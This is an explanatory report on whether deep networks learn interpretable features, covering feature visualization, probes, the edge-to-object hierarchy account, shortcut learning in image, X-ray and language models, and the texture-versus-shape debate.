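# Whether the features deep networks learn are interpretable: shortcut features and feature hierarchies

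## What a feature is, and the standard account of what layers learn

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It processes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, in a series of steps to produce an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. Engineers decide how many steps there are and how they connect, but training determines what each step computes. The early steps of an image network are usually described as detecting edges, later steps as combining edges into parts of objects, and the last steps as combining parts into whole objects. People often describe language networks in a similar way, with early steps representing words and later steps representing abstract relations. Experiments disagree about how accurate these descriptions are, and they disagree more than textbooks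 suggest.

### Networks and how they learn

Each processing step is a layer, made up of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review of the field in *Nature*, the most popular such function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The pattern of activations across a layer is that layer's representation of the input.

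To train a network, a program feeds it some labelled examples, measures the error in its outputs, and calculates for each weight how much the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. These amounts form the gradient, and the program moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to it. Repeating this over many small batches of examples is called stochastic gradient descent. The error usually depends on the output alone, so nothing in the procedure rewards an intermediate unit for responding to something a person would recognise.

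Most of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, which were designed for images. A unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the layer below. Copies of the unit with identical weights cover every other patch, so the same pattern produces a response wherever it appears. The grid of responses is called a feature map. Pooling layers then keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood, which makes the pattern's exact position matter less. The area of the image that affects a unit grows with each layer, because each unit combines the responses of several units below it.

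Transformers, the design behind today's language models, split text into words or pieces of words and represent each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each list draw on information from other lists, and a small network then processes each list separately. A residual connection carries the input of each operation forward unchanged and adds the operation's result to it.

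Many image networks also have residual connections. Ricci and Serre (2020) explain in *Hierarchical Models of the Visual System* that if a block of layers computes A(x) from its input x, the residual connection makes the block's output x + A(x). Training can push A towards zero, in which case x passes through almost unchanged and the data in effect skip the block. They consider some networks with hundreds of layers "only superficially deep" for this reason. A feature found in layer 40 may therefore be the result of fewer than forty steps of computation.

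### Features and cues

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a component inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This has caused much confusion, so this report uses two terms. A cue is a property of the input, such as outline, surface pattern or colour, whether or not any network responds to it. A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and represents internally. For example, grass in a photograph is a cue, but a network has a grass feature only if something inside it varies with the presence of grass.

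Researchers still disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Early work looked at single units, but many units are polysemantic, so they have no single meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a unit as polysemantic if inputs belonging to two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing its activation affects behaviour connected with both.

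The usual alternative is a direction. A layer with m units produces m numbers, which fix a point in a space of m dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of units. On the linear representation hypothesis, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts as a working assumption, the activity a(x) that an input x produces is roughly a weighted sum:

a(x) ≈ f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

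Here φᵢ is the fixed direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in x. When φᵢ points along one axis, the feature corresponds to a single unit. The best-known example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers a language network uses to represent words. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites the 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

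The formula allows n to exceed m. Under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap and interfere. Researchers don't know these directions in advance, so the directions have to be learned too. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In much current work, "feature" means an entry in that dictionary. The entries are often easier to interpret than single units, though *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that they are not the only way to decompose the same activity.

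*Understanding AI from the Inside* reserves "feature" for a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which makes every feature interpretable by definition. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* defines a feature as a specific pattern in the input that a layer encodes. This leaves open whether anyone can understand the pattern, so only under this second definition can an experiment test whether features are interpretable.

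### Visualization, probes and interventions

Feature visualization produces a picture of what activates a chosen unit. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by running a trained image network in reverse. They fed in a photograph, picked one activation, set all the others in that layer to zero and projected the remaining one back through the layers to the pixels. Pooling discards positions, so during the forward pass they recorded where the largest response in each pooling region occurred. The result looks like a fragment of the photograph, with the structures that drove the activation emphasised. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map and showed the fragments side by side so that viewers could see what they had in common. An older method, from Erhan and colleagues in 2009, adjusts an image's pixels by gradient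 steps to maximise the unit's activation.

The pictures are evidence about what a unit responds to. They are weaker evidence about the layer because, as Zeiler and Fergus concede in the published version of their paper, each one shows a single activation rather than the joint activity of many. Someone also has to look at nine fragments and name what they show. A review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), counts it as a major limitation that this person is usually the one who developed the method.

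A linear probe tests whether a layer contains certain information. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the layer's activity for each, and trains a linear classifier (a weighted sum compared with a threshold) to predict a property of the input from that activity. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the property is present in the layer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in another form. Even when the probe succeeds, the rest of the network may never compute anything like it, since the researcher added the probe.

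Researchers can address that problem by intervening on the network. They change the activity of a unit or along a direction and observe the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this as a test that any claimed feature should pass, meaning that raising or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept.

Suppose someone trains a network to sort photographs of crockery into cups and plates, and every cup in the training photographs is blue and every plate white. She then trains a probe on the fourth layer, using new photographs with the colours mixed, and it identifies the object's shape correctly 97% of the time. When she takes a blue cup and shifts the layer's activity along the probe's direction until the probe's output is "plate", the network still classifies the object as a cup. It does the same when she edits the photograph to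 give the blue cup the outline of a plate. Shifting the activity along the direction for colour, however, changes the network's answer to "plate". The network therefore classifies these photographs by colour, even though the layer also encodes shape. It might still use shape for inputs she didn't test, such as a grey object.

Real networks carry information that their task does not need. Ricci and Serre cite 2016 work by Hong and colleagues in which the later stages of convolutional networks still encoded an object's position, size and pose fairly well, although an object's category does not depend on its position.

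Zeiler and Fergus's experiments include something close to the crockery case. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded two things at each position: the activity of the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, and the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. For a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both. For a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, but the classification depended on a dog. A grey square disturbs every feature that draws on the covered patch, so the test cannot identify which feature is responsible. But it does show that the most active feature in a layer need not be the one that determines the classification.

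### Where the standard account came from

The idea of a hierarchy from simple to complex features began in physiology. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple. A typical simple cell responded to a slit or edge of light at one position and orientation, and turning a slit by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70, the complex cells, were also selective for orientation but still responded when the position shifted. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives its input from a set of simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least one of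 them. They inferred these connections, without tracing them, from the match between the two kinds of response and from the discovery that cells with a common orientation lie together in columns. They warned that their diagrams "should not be interpreted literally".

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned the proposal into a computer simulation. The neocognitron stacks modules that each have a layer of S-cells and a layer of C-cells. S-cells learn to respond to particular patterns, and a C-cell responds whenever at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does. By then, experiments had found direct connections to complex cells from the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex, which bypass the simple cells. Fukushima therefore wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's model "does not hold in its original form". He still used it to describe the main flow of information, and hypothesised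 that the hierarchy continues up to cells that each respond to one whole pattern. The hierarchy thus entered the design of artificial networks as an assumption, well before Zeiler and Fergus looked for one in a large trained network.

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first layer's filters can be displayed directly as small images. Projections from the higher layers showed that layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour; layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh; layer 4 to things typical of a class, such as dog faces and birds' legs; and layer 5 to entire objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Zeiler and Fergus took this to show that the features are hierarchical, and also used the pictures to improve the network's design.

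The progression is weaker evidence than it seems. A layer-5 unit is built to draw on a larger area of the image than a layer-2 unit, so we should expect its preferred patterns to be somewhat larger and more intricate. The pictures also don't show that the dog units in layer 5 get their activity from the dog-face units in layer 4.

In the textbook wording, from LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and locations, the second detects motifs (small arrangements of edges), the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Others tend to drop the original "typically" and "may" when they repeat the passage. The account rests on the argument that natural signals are built up in levels, from edges to objects in images and from sounds to words to sentences in speech and text,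 and that deep networks exploit this. The premise about signals is plausible, but it does not imply that a network's layers reproduce those levels, since a network trained only to get labels right can exploit any other regularity that predicts them. The account has lasted nonetheless, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* still gives increasing abstraction with depth as background knowledge.

LeCun and colleagues also held that a system with 5 to 20 layers can be sensitive to the details that distinguish a Samoyed from a white wolf while ignoring the background. A layer-5 feature map that Zeiler and Fergus had published two years earlier fits badly with this. The photographs that activated it most appeared to have little in common, but the projections showed that it responded to the grass in the background rather than to the objects in front. Since some kinds of animal appear on grass more often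 than others, such a feature could well help to predict labels. Zeiler and Fergus did not report whether it ever changed how the network classified an image.

The standard account combines three claims: features of the objects themselves determine the network's answer, later features are built from earlier ones, and people can say what the features mean. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can use interventions to test which features determine the answer, and can examine how one layer's activity produces the next to test whether later features are built from earlier ones. Establishing what the features mean takes human judgement, preferably checked against something other than the judge's first impression. The grass unit is about as easy to name as a unit can be, but its name doesn't show whether the network relied on it or which earlier features fed into it. A network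 could also determine its answer using features that nobody can name and still build each layer's features strictly from the layer before.

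## Shortcut features and why networks learn them

When a network labels cows by detecting the grass around them, its answers depend on the background rather than on features of the cows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such failures from vision, language and robotics and gives them a common definition.

### Which rules count as shortcuts

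The definition concerns decision rules, which are mappings from inputs to answers. It sorts the rules that fit the training data into three kinds. An overfitting rule fails a like test, which uses new examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data. A shortcut passes the like test but fails when conditions change in ways the task was meant to cover, and the feature it depends on is a shortcut feature. The intended solution passes the like test and keeps working under those changes. It depends on the core feature, the one the designer meant the network to use.

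In a toy demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues, the training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small fully connected network learned to classify the shapes by location, and did no better than random guessing once they moved. Counting white pixels would also have worked on test images like the training ones, because the moons were smaller. The design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from using location in this way, so the shortcuts a network can take depend partly on its design.

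Suppose someone trains a network on 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 95% of them, the cow stands on grass or the camel on sand, and in the rest the backgrounds are swapped. The table gives the accuracy of four rules, in per cent. In the third test, a coin toss decides each background, and in the fourth, 95% of the cows are on sand and 95% of the camels are on grass.

| Rule | Training photographs | Like test | Random backgrounds | Mostly reversed backgrounds |
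|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every photograph, guess on new ones | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Background only | 95 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Background, plus the 500 exceptions memorised | 100 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Perfect recognition of the animal's shape | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing on new images similar to the training images can reveal pure memorisation, but the background rule still scores high. If some animals were half hidden and a shape rule scored only 93%, it would rank below the background rule on this test.

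A biased dataset makes a shortcut possible, but a network trained on these same photographs would not be using one if it classified them by shape. A simple feature can also be the intended one rather than a shortcut, as colour is for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### Predictivity and availability

Shape is the better predictor in this example, so a learner that chose features by predictivity alone would use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a feature's availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the input, also matters.

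A rough calculation for a very simple model shows how a more available feature can outweigh a more reliable one. At the start, the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. Under the usual loss, each photograph changes a weight in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability of the correct class, and this gap starts at 0.5. For a shape feature that is always right, all 10,000 photographs change the weight in the same direction, for a total of 5,000. The background feature is right 9,500 times and wrong 500 times, so its total is 4,500. These totals scale with the strength of the feature's activity. If the background fills most of the frame and its activity is four times as strong, its weight moves 3.6 times as fast, and each unit of that weight also has four times the effect on the output.

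The network therefore learns the background first, which slows its learning of shape. Once it assigns 95% probability to whichever animal the background suggests, the gap is 0.05 for 9,500 photographs and 0.95 for the other 500. The pull towards shape is now 9,500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.95 = 950, less than a fifth of what it was. With longer training, the network could still learn shape, but a large network may memorise the 500 exceptions first. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

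Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve of variance 1 whose centre is yμ_s or yμ_c. The predictivity of feature i is the chance that its sign matches the label:

ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ)) = ½(1 + erf(μᵢ/√2))

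Here erf is the error function from statistics, and a larger μᵢ gives a more reliable feature. The network receives only a mixture of the two, as a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The w's are random unit vectors. Each α sets how much its feature is amplified, and raising a feature's α makes it more available but not more predictive.

Because the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. The measure of shortcut bias allows for this:

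bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Hermann and colleagues measure reliance by having the network classify 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c. Reliance is how closely the network's answers follow the sign of z_s minus how closely they follow the sign of z_c.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the worse predictor. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64 to 1, this bias grew as the network got deeper. Linear models showed little of the bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it.

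Hermann and colleagues also analysed an idealised, very wide network with one hidden layer. With linear units, it is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. With max(0, z) units, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04, so the network favours the less predictive feature once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. Because the theorem relies on a quadratic approximation and covers only one hidden layer, it cannot establish their claim that shortcut bias is "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures".

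Their experiments on photographs are more relevant to practice. They trained an 18-layer residual network on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs types of bird with types of background, and fixed the predictivity of the bird at 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background each raised accuracy. Those edits changed how available the background was, so availability helps determine which feature the network relies on.

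### Simplicity bias

A simple relation to the label can make a feature available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. The simplest features need one piece, while a feature on which the two classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

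In Shah and colleagues' main image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy and relied on the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the vehicles between pictures, the networks' outputs hardly changed. The vehicles could be learned, since one of the four networks scored 95.4% when trained on them alone.

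A second experiment resembles the example of the cows and camels. Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy and many seven-band features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on test data like their training data, but fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature reached 100%. The simple feature had therefore lowered accuracy by about five points even on data like the training data, and a search over training settings did not recover the loss.

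These are constructed datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the reliance on such data to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Natural photographs may not contain a split as clean as digit against truck. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, provide some evidence from real images, including tissue slides, textiles and ground surfaces. Networks trained on these images depended mostly on a few low-frequency components, gradual variations across the image such as shading. Deleting these components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on test images similar to the training images, and by up to 40% on images with added corruptions such as fog. The networks had evidently not been using better information in the finer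 detail. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of everyday objects, the same deletion raised accuracy by only 0.6%, so the size of the effect varies considerably with the kind of image.

A feature's simplicity also affects how much of the network's internal representation it takes up. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. A plot of the layer's two main directions of variation showed two clusters, which corresponded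 entirely to the easy feature.

The order of learning explains part of this gap, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that a network can represent a non-linear feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent. Neither feature in this experiment was a shortcut, because the task required both. But anyone who judged the network by its most prominent internal pattern would have concluded that it computed only the easy feature.

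### An attempt at a formal definition

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, try to define shortcuts without referring to anyone's intentions. For a task with two classes, they define a feature as a function of the input that takes two values. A feature is a core feature if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share a label. They define a shortcut relative to another feature, and test for it using pairs of inputs on which the two features disagree.

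Let α be the background and β the animal's shape. The set Ω_α contains pairs with different backgrounds and the same shape, and Ω_β contains pairs with the same background and different shapes. For each set, the score S is the share of pairs for which the network gives the same answer to both images, minus the share in which both images have the same true label. The background is a shortcut relative to shape if S_α < S_β, and the shortcut bias is (S_β − S_α)/2.

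A network that classifies images by background alone gives different answers for the two images in every Ω_α pair, although the two share a label, so S_α = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for both images in every Ω_β pair, although their labels differ, so S_β = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the maximum. A network that recognises shape perfectly scores 0 on both sets and has no bias.

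Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. They also prove that if a core feature exists and the network's accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1, some shortcut exists. They take this to show that shortcuts are nearly unavoidable, but their definition of a shortcut is too broad. Whenever a network errs on only part of a class, its own answer is a two-valued function of the input that meets the definition, so a mistake caused by a blurred photograph would count as shortcut learning. Their definition of a core feature is too strict, because it requires a perfect match with the labels. The 90% core feature in Hermann and colleagues' data would not qualify.

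Their account of training assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core and shortcut features. Under that assumption, training favours the shortcut when each update is computed from the whole dataset, and the core feature when it is computed from small random batches. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias. Training on random batches cannot be a general remedy, though, because Shah and colleagues also did this and their networks still relied on the simplest feature alone.

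### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the scans showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two sources and 0.815 on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

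Ranking scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia on the pooled data. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of scans from each one. To test whether the pneumonia network used this information, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with controlled rates of pneumonia. When the rates were equal at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own data. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network's score on the pooled data rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

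The Indiana scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). In two of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, Zech and colleagues found no significant drop. The controlled training sets are better evidence, because they differed only in the relation between hospital and disease.

### Shortcuts in language models

Networks trained on language can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early transformer, could pick the correct line of argument more often than chance by checking for the word "not". HANS, a 2019 dataset by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, tested whether models could judge if one sentence follows from another. It used pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the clerk" and "The judge thanked the clerk", in which the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow. Models of the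 time often relied on surface patterns like this overlap.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem persists in models with far more training. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly documented family of language models, on facts from Wikipedia, using one sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech) for each type of fact. The largest version, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 40% in a pattern taken from another type of fact. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

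Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, as in "X has a fundamental association with Y". Apart from the name of the subject, only the pattern indicated which fact the prompt called for, so a sensible reader would have used it too. When they replaced key words with their opposites and kept the pattern, accuracy stayed at 90% or above. The models were therefore making little use of what the sentence meant, which is harder to justify. Random words in the same pattern did lower accuracy, to between 13% and 24%.

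They also tested models they had not fine-tuned. On a sentiment task using short messages, with key words replaced by synonyms, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% on prompt patterns classed as familiar and 36% on the others. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Shaib and colleagues classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and a model tends to do worse on rewordings of prompts it already got wrong. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm its training data. They did not test reasoning models.

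In 2026, research on shortcuts has extended to models that reason in steps and use tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents trained to search the web or run code through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. During training, a meaningless index tag was attached to some of the factual questions, for which searching was useful. When the same tag appeared on mathematics problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. Tags attached to mathematics problems in training had almost no effect on the use of code, although the data were equally unbalanced. The agents had improved steadily on factual questions and hardly at all on mathematics, so they may learn such cues only where training is changing their behaviour.

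*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small models to compute (a − b) × c in steps, using arithmetic that wraps around at 38. The models skipped the intermediate step more often when c had certain values that make an answer of 0 likely, such as 0 or 19. The paper calls these values shortcut features. The name fits c = 19, because the answer is then 0 only when a − b is even, but when c = 0 the answer is always 0, so skipping the subtraction is a correct simplification under any conditions.

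At larger scale, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) finds that accidental associations in training text lead to confident, consistent factual errors, and that these errors persist as models grow. Together, these studies make it likely that shortcuts remain a problem in language models. But in most of the studies, researchers planted the cue, so the results are better evidence that language models can learn shortcuts than of how often they learn them from ordinary text.

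### How far the argument goes

These findings support the argument that high accuracy on test data similar to the training data is poor evidence that a network uses the core features. Training data contain features that stop being predictive when conditions change. Which features a network relies on depends partly on their availability, and the features that fail are often the more available ones. Testing on similar data does not reveal which features the network relies on.

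The role of availability has the strongest support, because Hermann and colleagues varied it while holding predictivity fixed. The X-ray results leave little doubt that real data contain unreliable features. The claim that unreliable features tend to be the available ones is less secure, and Shah and colleagues proposed it only as a hypothesis. It fits the X-ray results, where networks identified the hospital almost perfectly and pneumonia much less well. But availability also depends on the network's design, as the stars and moons example shows, so the claim needs separate evidence for each task.

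Shah and colleagues and Şirin and colleagues both found that some shortcuts lower a network's score even on test data that resembles the training data. But a score of 95% looks poor only after someone has removed the simple feature, retrained the network and obtained 100%.

Classifiers can also rely on a shortcut to varying degrees. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint pattern over photographs in ten classes and varied how often the pattern matched the object. They then trained linear probes on fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks, and tested the probes on images whose pattern belonged to the wrong class. Accuracy was 57% when the pattern had matched at chance level in training, 45% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 11% when it had always matched.

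Shortcut learning depends on the network as well as the data. If the pattern always matches the object, nothing in the training set shows which of the two the designer cares about, so it makes little sense to blame the network for choosing the pattern. But when they match only 95% of the time, the 500 exceptions among the cows and camels are evidence in favour of shape, and a learner guided by predictivity would use them. Hermann and colleagues trained linear and non-linear models on identical data, and the non-linear ones had the larger bias. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored features that were perfect predictors. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simple functions can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are harder for the network than others.

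Better data still help, but they are hard to obtain, and further training can undo their benefit. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia on X-rays. The researchers removed differences in patients' ages, cropped the images to the lungs and avoided several known processing artefacts, but the networks still detected signs of where each image came from. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on data in which the pattern matched the class only at chance level, and these networks reached 31% accuracy on the conflicting images. One more pass through data in which the pattern reliably indicated the class cut this to 5%.

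Another objection, that "shortcut" only describes what the designer wanted, is partly right. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and nothing about stars and moons makes shape more correct than location. If a camera will only ever see cows in meadows and camels in deserts, the background is a good feature. Calling a feature a shortcut therefore requires stating the conditions under which the network has to work. Once they are stated, whether the feature keeps predicting is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the designer's wishes.

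The X-ray network's shortcut matters even to a designer who only wants the network to work at the hospitals where it was trained. One could defend using the hospital as a cue, since a doctor may reasonably take the local rate of pneumonia into account, but the cue can't help a hospital rank its own patients because it is the same for all of them. The network scored 0.931 on the pooled scans, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, its two training sites.

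## Whether image networks recognise objects by texture or by shape

On the standard account, an image network recognises a cat by combining edges into ears and paws, and those into a cat. A network could also recognise many cats by the texture of their fur, whatever their outline. Researchers have argued since 2018 about which description fits trained networks better, and studies from 2025 and 2026 still reach opposite conclusions. The researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what counts as shape.

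### Texture, local shape and global shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. A photograph packed with bottles is a texture because any large patch of it resembles any other, but a single bottle is not. The paper defines an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline.

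Later studies distinguish local shape from global shape. Local shape is the form of a part, such as a beak or the rim of a wheel. Global shape is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) defines global shape as the configuration of the local components. Cutting a photograph of a bicycle into large tiles and shuffling them removes most of the global shape, but a wheel that fits inside one tile keeps its local shape.

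Texture and local shape are hard to distinguish. The photograph packed with bottles contains many small bottle outlines, so a network that labels it "bottle" may be detecting either the texture or the outlines.

### The cue-conflict test

In a cue-conflict test, the shape in each image belongs to one class and the texture to another. Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then merged pairs of pictures by style transfer, producing images such as a cat with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. This method adjusts an image's pixels until the activity it produces in a trained network resembles that produced by the object picture, while the correlations between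 feature maps resemble those for the texture picture.

The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture categories matched from the analysis. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the researchers mapped the networks' answers onto the same 16 categories.

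If n_s is the number of images assigned to the shape's category and n_t the number assigned to the texture's category, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape category or the texture category, and a score below 50% is called a texture bias. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, had one of 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

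The human preference for shape is hard to suppress. Another ten people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) cites work by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learning unfamiliar objects relied on shape even though texture was the better predictor, while networks did not.

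The strength of the networks' texture bias depends on how the images are made. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer, and the bias was weaker. They consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly.

To test whether a network of the same design could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces each photograph's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in these images, but contours mostly do. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%. It also transferred well to ordinary photographs, where the correct class was among its five highest-ranked answers 82.6% of the time (its top-5 accuracy). A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs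 had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on the stylized ones. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that texture bias comes from the training data rather than the network's design, and suggested that texture serves as a shortcut.

They also argued that shape bias makes networks more robust, but their figures only partly support this. The network trained on stylized images performed better than the standard one on most of the distortions in their laboratory tests, but worse on blur. On a separate benchmark of 15 corruptions such as fog and pixelation, its average error score was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. Training on both stylized and standard images reduced the score to 69.3. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training images rather than from a preference for shape.

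### Classifying from small patches

Networks may have little need to learn global shape to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that cannot use global shape. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image. A linear classifier computes the evidence for each class from each square, and the network averages this evidence over the whole image. The position of a square has no effect on the result, so five separate wheels would count as more evidence for a bicycle than a real bicycle with two wheels.

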